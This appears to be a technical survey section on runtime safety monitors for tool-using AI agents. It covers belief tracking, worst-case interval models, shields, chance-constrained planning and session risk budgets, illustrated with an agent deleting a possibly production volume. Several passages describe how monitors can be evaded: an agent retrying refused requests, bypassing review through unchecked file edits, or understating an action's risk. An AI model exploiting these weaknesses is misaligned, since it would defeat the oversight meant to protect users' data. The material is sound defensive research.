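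Five general models found a smaller share of obligations when more actions followed the earliest one. The average share was 42.8% when at most four actions followed it and 25.5% when more than sixteen did. The average also fell from 58.3% in runs with one obligation to 23.6% in runs with five. These trends may partly overlap, because a run with five obligations is more likely to have one that arose early. Still, the first trend is what one would expect if the models gave too little weight to older evidence.

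ObligationGuard is a small model, Qwen3-8B, trained on 40,000 artificial trajectories. GPT-5.6 Sol planned each task and the obligations the agent would neglect, then wrote a matching trajectory. Training raised the share of obligations found from 15.3% to 57.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol also proposed the test labels and judged whether answers matched them, so some of this improvement may come from learning how that model describes obligations. Human reviewers checked 400 of its judgments and agreed with 95%.

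Another experiment does not depend on those labels. An agent running on Qwen3.8-27B worked on 186 programming tasks. When it first tried to finish, a guard model listed any remaining obligations, and the agent could then continue working. Without guidance, 6.5% of the solutions (12) passed both the functional and the safety tests. Asking the agent to recheck its own work raised this to 8.1%, guidance from Claude Opus 4.8 to 12.4%, and guidance from ObligationGuard to 15.1% (28). ObligationGuard helped with 16 of the 39 solutions that had worked but were unsafe, and it broke 3 others. Most of the agent's solutions did not work at all, with or without guidance.

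A monitor can use a much simpler form of memory when someone can state an obligation in advance. For traffic rules, *ProbGuard* starts a countdown when a condition arises, such as a green light with a clear road, and records a violation if the required response does not follow in time. A similar rule could require an agent to delete any temporary copy of a database before finishing its task. A longer log doesn't weaken the countdown, but this method covers only the obligations that someone has written down.

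### Reviewing the whole run or each step

*Trajectory review* judges a run as a whole, usually after it has ended. It can use evidence that appeared late and find obligations that the agent never fulfilled. A model that is good at trajectory review is not necessarily good at judging the next action. Zheng and colleagues found that AgentDoG, a small model trained to diagnose complete runs, diagnosed them better than the model it was built from but was worse at judging single steps.

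Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, examined what happens when monitors have to act during a run. They marked three points in each unsafe trajectory: the step where the risk first became visible, the step that broke the rules, and the last step at which stopping the agent would still prevent the harm. A monitor that waits for the first point has some evidence to justify an interruption, and one that waits beyond the third is too late. Across five sets of recorded runs, they measured how often each monitor failed to act in time and how often it interrupted a safe run:

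| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent (built to judge whole runs) | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| AgentDoG (built to judge whole runs) | 8.2% | 58.7% |
| StepSafe, larger version | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |

The two monitors built for whole runs caught the most harm, but only by interrupting most of the safe runs too. Avoiding such interruptions is hard partly because a monitor can make a mistake at every step. If it had an independent 1% chance of wrongly blocking each harmless step, it would interrupt about 39% of harmless 50-step runs.

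Gu and colleagues trained their own monitor to change its response as a run proceeds. It should let the agent continue before any risk is visible, ask the user while an answer could still help, and stop the agent at the last step where harm is preventable. The smaller version of the monitor first intervened at that last step or the one before it in 59.1% of unsafe runs. It intervened earlier in 19.5%, and too late or never in 21.3%. The runs were recordings, so the test does not show how an agent would have reacted to an interruption or what a user would have answered.

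How long a monitor can wait before judging an action depends on whether the action can still be undone. It can wait until the agent tries to finish before dealing with a forgotten temporary file, provided nobody has read the file in the meantime. It has to judge a deletion before it happens, using whatever history exists at that point. A reviewer reading the complete PocketOS session would have had the best evidence of what went wrong, but it would have been too late to prevent it.

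## What if the monitor's model of the world or of the agent is wrong?

The belief update gives the right answer only if its probabilities are right. In the running example, two clean readings lower the belief that volume V holds production data to 0.40%, so the monitor allows the deletion. That figure assumes that a warning appears for 60% of production volumes. If the real rate is below about 55%, the risk after two clean readings is still above the 0.5% threshold, so the monitor is wrong to allow the deletion, and nothing in the log would show the mistake.

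Some events have no reliable probability. For example, nobody can say how often an agent will copy production data into a staging volume when its instructions, tasks and underlying model keep changing. Engineers who monitor aircraft and robots deal with both problems by calculating the highest risk consistent with what they know.

### Risk when some choices have no probability

*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) uses the example of an autonomous aircraft coming in to land while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway to introduce the problem. A perception system reports the vehicle's position as right, middle or left. It is sometimes wrong, though less often once the aircraft is close. Tests can measure its error rates, but there are no probabilities for whether the vehicle will wait or go ahead. The monitor must decide from the reported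 positions alone whether the aircraft should abort the landing.

Their model resembles a POMDP without rewards, and its actions stand for whatever the model leaves open. A *scheduler* is a rule that settles all the open choices. Each state s has a risk r(s), such as the probability of a crash within the next few steps. The risk of an observation sequence τ is then:

R(τ) = maximum over all schedulers σ of [ sum over all states s of P_σ(s | τ) × r(s) ]

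P_σ(s | τ) is the belief in state s after the observations τ, calculated as if σ had made every open choice. The monitor raises an alarm when R(τ) exceeds a chosen threshold.

An AI agent with an unknown policy fits this form. Its decisions are the open choices, and each policy it might follow is a scheduler. The resulting bound holds whether the agent is careful, careless or hostile, as long as the rest of the model is right.

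This protection can keep the worst-case risk high despite reassuring evidence. Suppose the agent ran a script that the monitor could not read, and the script might have copied production data into V. Suppose also that such copying leaves a line in the log nine times out of ten, and the log contains no such line. Evidence excludes a policy only if it could never have occurred under that policy, and the log sometimes fails to record copying. The missing line therefore doesn't exclude a policy of copying the data every time, so the worst-case risk is 100%.

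### Sets of states, one belief, or many beliefs

How the monitor calculates R(τ) depends on what the model contains. If the model has open choices but no probabilities, the monitor lists the states that fit the observations and takes the highest risk among them. In the landing example, four states remain after the reports "right, middle, left". In one of them, the vehicle is in the middle and the aircraft is at its closest, so the monitor must treat the landing as very risky, however unlikely that state is.

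If the model has probabilities but no open choices, the monitor keeps a single belief and updates it as before. When the vehicle's choices are fixed in one particular way, the probability of that dangerous state after the same three reports is only 0.01%.

For a model with both, the monitor must keep a set of beliefs, one for each way of settling the choices. In the landing example, changing one choice leaves a 2.9% chance that the vehicle is still in the middle while the aircraft is one stage further out. The set is usually infinite, because a scheduler can also choose at random. But the highest risk is always at a corner of the set, so the monitor needs to store only the corners.

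Even the corners can be too many to track. Junges and colleagues construct a model with n separate parts, each with a "high" and a "low" state. Every combination of highs and lows is a corner, so the model has 2ⁿ corners but only 2n + 1 states. With 41 states, it has more than a million corners. They also prove that a monitor cannot always discard the corners that look harmless, because later observations may turn any of them into the most dangerous one. Ignoring unlikely states is not safe either. In one of their examples, a monitor that rounded a probability of 25% down to zero would conclude that the next observation was impossible.

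Their solution avoids storing beliefs:

1. Copy the model's states once for each observation in the record, so that each copy represents a state at a particular time.
2. Send any path that produces an observation different from the recorded one back to the start.
3. At the end of the record, send each remaining path to an "alarm" state with a probability equal to the risk of its final state.
4. Find the choices that make reaching the alarm state most likely.

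Only paths that match the record can reach the end, so the maximum in step 4 equals R(τ), after rescaling if the risks are not probabilities. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds this maximum in time that grows polynomially with the sizes of the model and the record. However, memory use grows with the length of the record.

Junges and colleagues compared the two approaches with a limit of one second per update. On a landing model with 20,232 states and a sensor whose accuracy changed, belief tracking finished none of the 50 test sequences, while the new method finished all 50, at lengths of up to 500 observations. Belief tracking worked well on a robot-refuelling model, where the open choices hardly affected the belief.

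### Learning a model that errs on the side of caution

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes how to learn a monitor's model from recorded runs. It defines the *ideal monitor* as the one whose risk estimates have the smallest average squared error. The ideal monitor knows the true probabilities but receives the same observations as any other monitor, so aliasing can still mislead it. A *cautious monitor* reports a risk at least as high as the ideal monitor's for every observation sequence. The goal is to find a cautious monitor as close to the ideal one as possible.

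The monitor can allow for errors in its model by replacing each transition probability with an interval. It then reports the highest risk under any model that fits the intervals. If the true model is among them, the monitor is cautious, because the risk it reports is at least as high as the true model's estimate.

The same reasoning applies to the 60% warning rate in the running example. Suppose it comes from 50 production volumes, 30 of which showed a warning. A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, runs from 45% to 74%. If the other probabilities are exact, the risk after two clean readings lies between 0.18% and 0.75%. A monitor using the estimate of 0.40% would allow the deletion, but a cautious one using the upper figure would block it. Bringing that figure below the threshold would take records of nearly 500 production volumes. Since only 2%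 of volumes hold production data, someone would have to check nearly 25,000 randomly chosen volumes to find that many.

The learning program starts with very wide intervals and narrows them as recorded runs arrive. It then looks for observation sequences whose risk is still uncertain and collects more runs like them. If the list of states is correct, the intervals converge on the true probabilities as the data grow without limit. The proof does not guarantee that the intervals contain those probabilities for any finite amount of data.

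In a model of two robots avoiding each other, a monitor using single estimates underestimated the risk for almost half of the test sequences, while the interval monitor almost never did. Most of the underestimates were small, but in a model designed to have dangerous regions that runs rarely visit, the single-estimate monitor sometimes rated high-risk sequences as low-risk. The interval monitor's false-alarm rate generally stayed close to the ideal monitor's.

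The interval monitor was not always cautious when the list of states was incomplete. After Skurka and colleagues hid some variables in a model of snakes and ladders, it underestimated some risks, as the single-estimate monitor did, though for fewer sequences. On the largest landing models, every learned monitor was far from the ideal one.

### A shield for unreliable perception

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, put the intervals on the observations instead. They assume that the effects of actions are known but that a neural network sometimes mislabels the current state. Their monitor is a *shield*, which allows only proposed actions that pass a safety test.

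They first run the network on labeled data and count how often it gives each label in each true state. They calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for each of these rates, wide enough that, with probability at least λ, every interval contains its true rate. During a run, the shield keeps a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state, loose enough to include every belief that fits the intervals. The shield permits an action only if the action is acceptable with probability at least β under every belief within the limits.

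In their worked example, the probability of state 1 is between 40% and 60%, and state 2 is the only alternative. The network then gives a label whose probability is 70–90% in state 1 and 20–40% in state 2. The lowest possible belief in state 1 is now 0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4), or 54%, and the highest is 87%. An action that is safe only in state 1 passes if β is 50% but fails if β is 60%.

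The guarantee is that, with probability at least λ over the choice of labeled data, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (β × γ)^H. Here γ is the lowest probability that an acceptable action keeps the system safe for one more step. The bound weakens quickly as runs get longer. For 20 steps with β at 95% and γ at 1, it is only 36%, while 66% of the runs in one test avoided failure.

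Two of the test systems had serious aliasing. In TaxiNet, an aircraft must follow the centre line of a runway. It has 16 states and 16 observation labels, but the network confuses positions so often that one label can fit several states that call for different steering. In Obstacle, a robot crosses a grid whose 50 states produce only three observations. A run fails if the system leaves the safe states, and it gets stuck if the shield blocks every action. These are the results over 200 runs, with each shield set to whichever threshold gave the fewest failures:

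| What the shield tracks | TaxiNet: failed | TaxiNet: stuck | Obstacle: failed | Obstacle: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1% | 99% |
| Set of possible states | 9% | 91% | 1% | 99% |
| One belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52.5% |
| All beliefs that fit the intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 5.5% | 80.5% |

The shield that used only the latest observation cut failures only by blocking almost everything, and none of its runs finished safely. Tracking the set of possible states did no better, because it treats a state with a 49% probability the same as one with a 0.01% probability. On a pole-balancing task where each observation nearly identified the state, every shield that Scarbro and Mangal could run finished at least 97% of runs safely, and none got stuck. Using more than the latest observation therefore matters mainly when aliasing is severe.

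### Do worst-case monitors block too much?

The Obstacle results support this objection. The interval shield finished 14% of runs safely, compared with 31.5% for the shield with one belief. Adjusting a threshold also achieved much of what the intervals did. With β lowered to 80%, the interval shield failed in 20.5% of runs and got stuck in 48.5%, no better than the simpler shield's 16% and 52.5%. The intervals' only advantage was to make even lower failure rates possible.

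The interval shield was more useful on TaxiNet than on Obstacle. On TaxiNet, the simpler shield failed in at least 35.5% of runs at every threshold Scarbro and Mangal tried. The interval shield lowered failures to 25.5% and finished slightly more runs safely (53%, against 49%), though with 200 runs for each setting, chance could explain part of this difference. The simpler shield is still the better choice on both tasks for maximizing safe completions, since at its best threshold it safely finished 63% of TaxiNet runs and 42% of Obstacle runs.

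Some of the extra blocking comes from assumptions that are more pessimistic than necessary. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) distinguishes static uncertainty, where an unknown probability has one fixed value, from dynamic uncertainty, where it can change at each visit to a state. A tool's error rate is often closer to static, but Scarbro and Mangal assume dynamic uncertainty because it is easier to compute and covers more cases. In the running example with the estimated warning rate, a warning followed by a clean reading gives a belief of 5.2%. With the interval from 50 volumes, the highest possible belief is 5.4% if both readings share one unknown rate and 8.4% if the rate can change between them.

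A monitor that is unsure of the true warning rate can plan for the worst case or average over all the rates that fit the 50 records. Here, planning for the worst case means blocking every call, which has an expected loss of 4.9 units per call. Allowing the deletion after two clean readings has an expected loss of 4.1 units if the true rate is 60% and 6.9 if it is 45%, so the cautious monitor loses 0.8 units more in the first case and 2.0 less in the second. If every rate was equally plausible beforehand, averaging gives a belief of about 0.42%, and the monitor would allow the call. Worst-case reasoning is easier to justify when an agent or attacker might exploit errors in the model than when the only problem is a shortage of records.

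Worst-case bounds can also deal with evidence that may be repeated. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for calculating an upper limit on the probability that an agent breaks a policy. The limit holds however the uncertain checks are correlated. In the running example, if nobody knows how two clean readings are related, the belief could be as high as 1.0%, so the monitor should block the call. On standard benchmarks for agents that use terminals and other tools, the method balanced security and usefulness better than earlier ones.

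### Which assumptions fail for software agents?

Engineers can list the positions of a vehicle near a runway, but nobody can list every combination of a company's server states, the user's goals and the agent's intentions. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) points out that even a language-model agent's own state is its whole transcript, which has no fixed length. The paper replaces the transcript with a finite set of abstract states, which requires the next abstract state to depend only on the current one and the action. The method also excludes environments that adapt to which agent is acting.

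A model of V with only the states "staging data" and "production data" leaves out a staging volume that holds the only copy of a backup. Wider intervals on the model's probabilities would not help, because none of those probabilities covers the missing state. The hidden variables in the snakes and ladders test caused the same kind of failure.

The model may also lack transitions that can happen. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a Clopper–Pearson interval cannot prove that a transition never happens, however many samples lack it. If none of 1,000 recorded runs put production data into V, the 95% interval still allows a probability of up to 0.37%. A common workaround is to assume a minimum probability for every transition that exists. *ProbGuard* instead adds a small constant to the count of every move that its expert's rules allow, so that the monitor does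 not treat an unrecorded move as impossible. Skurka and colleagues could use the laws of physics to decide which transitions were possible in their models, but there is no comparable limit on what a shell command can do.

Intervals based on past data also assume that the underlying rates have not changed. Scarbro and Mangal count errors separately for each true state, so their intervals remain valid if a new controller visits the states in different proportions, but not if the error rates themselves move outside the intervals. That might happen after a change to the camera or, for a software agent, to the log format. *ProbGuard* also learns the agent's behavior, so replacing the model behind the agent could make *ProbGuard*'s predictions wrong.

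Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show how to make a safety guarantee that doesn't depend on the agent. The monitor works out a set of actions it considers safe without relying on the agent's proposal, and its error rate is the probability that this set contains any unsafe action. The guarantee then holds for every agent, even if a hostile one takes over during the run.

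Testing proposals one at a time does not give this protection, because an agent can keep trying. If a monitor has an independent 5% chance of passing each unsafe proposal, the chance that it passes at least one is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. If Claude Code's reviewer had an independent 17% chance of missing each dangerous attempt, its chance of missing at least one would rise to 43% over the three attempts an agent can make before the user is asked. Successive attempts at the same goal are probably similar, so the real increase should be smaller.

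The guarantee also requires that the agent cannot bypass the monitor and cannot weaken the check through anything it supplies. Auto mode fails the first requirement because it lets agents edit project files without review. A rule that skipped the check whenever the agent reported high confidence would fail the second.

Wan and colleagues describe three ways to stay safe when a monitor cannot determine which state it is in. Designers can rule out the dangerous state in advance, for example by giving a staging agent credentials that cannot reach production volumes. The monitor can permit only actions that are safe in every remaining state, such as taking a snapshot of V. Or it can hand control to a fallback whose safety has been established separately.

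## How much risk may a plan carry when the true state is unknown?

Even a monitor with accurate probabilities can let through too much risk if it judges each action separately. If it allows 200 actions in a session, each with an independent 0.5% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%.

The threshold for single actions does not prevent this. After two clean readings, deleting volume V carries a 0.40% risk. Its expected loss is 4 units, and blocking it would lose 5, so the monitor allows it. The monitor would also allow 200 such deletions, with a 55% chance of destroying production data at least once. On average, allowing them is still better than blocking them, because it saves 1,000 units of delay and loses about 800. But a company that could not survive one such loss has reason to limit the chance that it ever happens.

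### Three ways to limit risk

A *chance constraint* requires the probability of a stated failure to stay below a fixed bound. A *chance-constrained POMDP* extends the ordinary model with a list of failures (combinations of state and action that must not occur) and a bound, Δ, on the probability that any of them ever occurs. The planner then looks for the policy (a rule that gives an action for every belief) with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy the bound.

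Planners can also subtract a penalty for failures from the reward, or limit the expected cost. The three methods can recommend different plans for the same problem. Suppose ten staging volumes have each had two clean readings, so each has an independent 0.40% chance of holding production data. Deleting a volume saves 5 units, but failure means taking production data offline, which loses 1,000 units. If the agent takes snapshots first, someone can restore the data, and the loss falls to 200 units for the outage. But storing ten snapshots cuts the total saving from 50 units to 15.

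| Plan | Saving | Chance of any failure | Expected loss | Saving minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all ten | 50 | 3.9% | 40 | 10 |
| Take snapshots, then delete all ten | 15 | 3.9% | 8 | 7 |
| Delete only two | 10 | 0.8% | 8 | 2 |

A planner that treats the loss as a penalty deletes all ten volumes. A limit of 10 units on the expected loss rules out that plan, and the best remaining one is to take snapshots first. A 1% limit on the chance of failure rules out both plans, so the planner deletes only two volumes.

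The chance constraint arguably leads to the worst choice here. Because it counts all failures alike, it rules out a plan with repairable failures and allows one that could permanently destroy data. If only permanent loss counted as failure, the snapshot plan would carry no risk (assuming the snapshots work) and the planner would choose it. So whoever writes the constraint has to define failure as carefully as they set the bound.

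*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, accounts for the size of the loss by averaging over the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. That average is about 800 units for deleting two volumes and about 210 for the snapshot plan. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes CVaR and chance constraints as different perspectives on risk. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) applies CVaR to the cost of each step, because the expected cost can look low even when the belief places much of its probability on high-cost states.

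The main argument for using a chance constraint instead of a penalty is that the designer can set the acceptable probability of failure directly. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, point out that industries such as aviation already state their safety requirements this way. With a penalty, the designer has to guess a number, see how often the resulting plan fails, and try again.

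### Adding up the risk of a plan

To apply the bound, a planner needs the *execution risk*, the probability that a plan followed from the current belief ever reaches a failure. Adding up the risks of the separate steps overstates it, because the sum is the expected number of failures and counts a run with two failures twice. For 200 independent steps at 0.5% each, the sum is 100%, but the execution risk is 63%. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* (Khonji, Jasour and Williams, 2019) shows that a chance-constrained problem can still be converted into one with a limit on expected cost. For example, if the first failure has a cost of 1 and later ones have a cost of 0, the expected cost equals the probability of failure.

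Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derived the execution risk for POMDPs. Let r(b) be the probability, under belief b, that the present state is a failure, for example a state in which production data is gone. Let er(b) be the execution risk from b. Then:

er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) × sum over all o of P(o | no failure so far) × er(b_o)

Here o is the next observation and b_o is the belief after receiving it. At the last step of the plan, er(b) is r(b). The formula comes from the following steps.

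1. Separate the cases where the present state is a failure, which have probability r(b), from those where it is not.
2. For the second group, remove the failure states from the belief and rescale the rest so that it adds up to 1.
3. Apply the plan's next action to this reduced belief. Calculate how likely each observation is and which new belief it leads to.
4. Average the execution risks of those new beliefs, weighted by the probabilities of the observations.

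*Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023) proves the corresponding formula for problems where the planner can see the state. There is then no belief to reduce, and the formula averages over the possible next states.

Step 2 matters when the risks are related. Suppose two volumes are attached at the same path, as in the Railway customer's case, and exactly one holds the production data, with either equally likely. Deleting the first has a 50% chance of destroying the data. If it doesn't, the data must be on the second, and deleting that one is certain to destroy it. The formula gives a risk of 50% + 50% × 100% = 100% for deleting both, whereas treating the two risks as independent gives 75%. Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. If the ten volumes in the table were copies of one another, either all or none would hold production data, and the risk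 of deleting all ten would be 0.40% instead of 3.9%.

### How RAO* searches for a plan

Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana and colleagues built the planning program RAO* on this formula. The program grows a tree from the current belief. Each action leads to several possible observations, and each observation leads to a new belief from which the program can consider further actions. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) explains that RAO* uses an estimate of future reward to guide its search toward promising branches and an estimate of future risk to identify branches to remove.

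The risk estimate that RAO* uses must never be higher than the true risk. If the estimate exceeds the risk still allowed under the bound, no continuation can satisfy the constraint, so RAO* can prune the branch without exploring it.

After a step with risk r, the rest of the plan may carry an execution risk of at most (Δ − r) / (1 − r), which follows from rearranging the formula. If the bound Δ is 1%, a first deletion at 0.40% leaves about 0.60%, and a second at the same risk leaves about 0.20%. A third deletion at 0.40% would exceed that, so RAO* would prune every plan that includes it.

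When a step can lead to several observations, the remaining bound applies to the average risk across them. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2022), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, restate the test for the branch that follows a single observation. To get that branch's limit, they subtract the risk already known in the other branches, each weighted by its probability, from the remaining bound and divide the result by the probability of this branch. If 1% remains and the other branches carry no risk, a branch that occurs one time in ten may carry a risk of up to 10%.

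A branch can pass this test and still break the constraint, because the test uses optimistic estimates of risk. RAO* therefore has to check the surviving plans again, which takes time, and stopping early is unsafe. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives an example with a risk bound of 2/3. If the search ends before exploring a particular state and counts the unexplored risk as zero, it can choose a plan whose true risk is 3/4. A monitor that has to answer while an agent waits would often have to stop the search early.

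The search can also be very slow. According to *Vulcan* (2018), RAO* finds the best plan quickly even for very large problems when its estimates are good, but good estimates are hard to construct for a poorly understood environment. In the worst case, it recalculates the best plan each time it adds states to the tree and may go through every possible policy. RAO* also needs finite lists of states, actions and observations. Its designers tested it on restoring a power supply and on autonomous scientific agents, where engineers can write such lists more easily than for a software agent.

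### Learning to estimate the risk

ConstrainedZero, the planner built by Moss and colleagues, replaces hand-made estimates with a neural network. The network receives a summary of the belief, such as the average position of an aircraft and the uncertainty around it. It returns the expected reward, the most promising actions and the probability of failure.

1. The planner runs many simulated episodes. Before each action, it searches ahead through possible future beliefs and uses the network's estimates wherever the search stops.
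2. When an episode ends, the program labels each step with the reward that followed and whether a failure occurred from that point on.
3. The program trains the network on these labels, and the next round uses the improved network.

During the search, the planner combines the risk now, p, with the estimated later risk, p′, as p + (1 − p) × p′. This formula resembles the one for execution risk, but Moss and colleagues assume that the two failures are independent and do not remove failed states from the belief. In the case of the two volumes, the formula would give a risk of 75%, but the true risk is 100%.

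A fixed risk bound Δ leaves a planner with no permitted action when every available action exceeds it. ConstrainedZero therefore keeps a separate threshold for each belief in the search. If the estimated risk of the action it has just explored exceeds the threshold, the threshold rises by η × (1 − Δ), where η is a small step size. Otherwise it falls by η × Δ. The threshold never falls below the lowest risk found among the available actions, so at least one action is always permitted. The planner also never applies a threshold stricter than Δ.

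Moss and colleagues tested the planner on three simulated problems. In the first, an agent on a line must stop at a goal although it can locate itself accurately only near a light some distance away. In the second, an aircraft must avoid a collision without raising unnecessary alerts. In the third, an operator injects carbon dioxide underground and must prevent leaks. The table gives the share of 100 runs that failed:

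| Problem | Bound | ConstrainedZero | Fixed threshold | Search without the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the goal | 1% | 1% | 66% | 1% |
| Avoiding a collision | 1% | 0% | 3% | 32% |
| Storing carbon dioxide | 5% | 5% | 69% | 100% |

On the first problem, the search without the network met the bound but earned an average reward of 1.9, compared with 13.1 for ConstrainedZero. ConstrainedZero also combined safety and reward better there than an otherwise similar planner that used penalties, even though Moss and colleagues tried penalties from 10 to 1,000.

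These runs are consistent with the bounds but are too few to confirm them. One failure in 100 runs gives a 95% interval of about 0.03% to 5.4% for the true failure rate. The size of the gap in the fixed-threshold column is more convincing. Moss and colleagues attribute it to the planner's failure to account for the outcomes of its own actions. Relaxing the threshold when every option is dangerous makes sense for an aircraft, which has to take some action. There is less reason to do so for a monitor, which can usually block the action or escalate it.

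Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, object that nobody knows how large the network's error is. The network learns from simulated data, which may differ from the real world. Their planner deletes dangerous actions from the search tree and removes their effect on the estimated value of earlier steps. Otherwise an early action could look attractive because of rewards that only a forbidden later action would bring. The planner can stop at any moment and return an action that is safe according to the part of the tree it has explored. In their simulations, it chose much safer actions than the comparison method, even after very little searching.

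*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes a substitute for planning over beliefs that needs less computation. The method uses a compact summary of recent observations and actions to learn the probability that each possible action will cause a violation within a short, fixed number of steps. This could warn a monitor that a deletion is about to cause a violation. It would be less useful against risk that builds up over 200 steps, because most of those steps fall outside the period the prediction covers.

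### A risk budget for a session

A monitor that does not choose the agent's actions can still track the total risk of the actions it has allowed. If the limit is 1% per session, the monitor can allow two independent deletions that each carry a 0.40% risk, for a total of 0.80%. A third would bring the total to 1.2%, so the monitor blocks or escalates it.

Dividing the budget evenly in advance would work badly. In a session of 200 actions, each could carry a risk of only 0.005%, so the monitor would block every deletion, while much of the budget might be reserved for harmless file reads that don't need it. *Risk-Bounded Dynamic Scheduling of Temporal Plans*, a doctoral thesis on scheduling, reports that moving the risk allowance to where conflicts arose solved an additional 10% of benchmark cases compared with an even split.

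Risk already taken also has to count against the budget for later decisions. Suppose a monitor recalculates after every action and checks only whether the remaining plan carries less than 1% risk. Each deletion that turns out to be harmless would then restore the full budget, so the monitor could allow 200 deletions in turn and reach the same 55% chance of disaster as a monitor with no budget. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) addresses this for problems where the state is visible. Its constraint covers the whole trajectory, so its policies may depend on information about that trajectory as well as on the current state.

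An account is weaker than a plan because the monitor usually has to decide on each request without seeing the later ones. If the agent begins with two unimportant deletions, they use up the budget, and the monitor has to refuse the deletion the user needed. A planner given the whole task could have saved the budget for that deletion. The monitor could reduce the problem by having the agent submit all its proposed deletions together.

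Keeping each session within its budget may not be enough for a company that runs many sessions. If 100 independent sessions a day each use their full 1%, the chance of at least one disaster that day is again 63%. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes a shared budget for all the agents that act for one customer. The software that runs the agents deducts each action's irreversible loss from this budget and refuses any action that would exceed what is left. In a controlled study, checks on single actions let a group of agents exceed the customer's risk limit by up to 48 times, because one event prompted many of them to act at once. The shared budget kept every run within the limit as long as the deductions were correct.

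Mohammadi acknowledges that deciding how much risk to count for each action is still unsolved. Agents or attackers may understate an action's risk, and losses may be related. In the running example, with records from only 50 production volumes, the risk after two clean readings could be as high as 0.75%. If each deletion carries that much risk, only one fits under the 1% bound. Any error in the estimated warning rate also applies to every volume the monitor checks, so the errors do not cancel out over a long session.

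### When an acceptable average hides a bad branch

A plan can satisfy a bound on total risk even if one possible course of events is very likely to end in failure. Zhitnikov and Indelman's 2022 paper gives an example with three equally likely observations. The chance of staying safe is 10% after the first and 100% after each of the others. The average is 70%, so the plan meets a 70% safety requirement, even though someone who receives the first observation knows that failure is very likely.

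The same can happen with volume V. Suppose an agent plans to read two independent tool outputs and then delete V whatever they contain. The plan has an execution risk of 2%, so a 2% bound permits it. In 1.7% of sessions, both outputs contain a warning, and the chance that V holds production data is then 42%. A planner rewarded for every deletion has no reason to stop after seeing both warnings, since the bound already allows for the risk in those sessions.

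*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) found a similar effect in checks on the tool calls of language models. A tool call has several fields, and the check had to keep the overall rate of violations below 10%. On a benchmark of attacks, violations that got through made up only 2.9% of all fields, but they included every target field the attacker had altered. When the check applied a separate limit to each kind of field, no altered target field got through.

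The usual remedy is to enforce the bound at every belief the plan might reach, as well as at the start. With a 2% bound, the monitor would then allow the deletion only after two clean readings, because one warning and one clean reading leave a risk of 5.2%. RAO* partly does this by applying the constraint from each belief at which the plan still has an action to take. Zhitnikov and Indelman object that each of these constraints still averages over everything that follows. Their version checks every future belief separately and requires a chosen share of the possible observation sequences to pass at every step. In their simulations, planning was much faster than with the older kind of constraint, but collisions were avoided no better, so the safety benefit remains unproven.

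Enforcing the bound everywhere can leave the planner with no permitted action. An agent might discover halfway through moving a database that the risk is 5% whether it continues or stops. If the bound forbids both, the monitor needs a separate rule for choosing between them, such as taking the less risky option and alerting someone.

Long plans are also a problem because the probability of avoiding failure falls with every step. A plan with a 0.1% risk per step has a total risk of about 1% after 10 steps and 18% after 200. Zhitnikov and Indelman consider this a flaw of chance constraints and suggest loosening the bound as the plan gets longer. That may suit a robot that replans continually and applies the same standard at each step. For a monitor with a session budget, loosening the bound would let risk accumulate, which the budget was meant to prevent.

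### Should a monitor decide by chance?

RAO* produces only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same belief. A policy that sometimes chooses at random can achieve a higher expected reward under the same risk bound. After two deletions at 0.40% each, the monitor has about 0.20% of risk left in its budget, which is too little for a deterministic monitor to allow a third. If the monitor allowed the third deletion half of the time, it would stay within the bound and save another 2.5 units on average. The planner in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees* calculates such probabilities with linear programming.

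For a monitor, the gain from randomising decisions is probably not worth the trouble. Users would see it allow a request in one session and refuse the identical request in the next for no apparent reason. An agent could also repeat a refused request until it got through, unless the monitor stored its first decision and recognised rewordings of the request.

### Who sets the bound?

Nobody has a principled way to choose Δ. Zhitnikov and Indelman wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, nobody had settled how the bound should vary with depth in the tree. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that manage computer networks, limits the probability that a system-changing action breaks a rule. It treats the limit as a value to calibrate for each deployment, not one the language model supplies.

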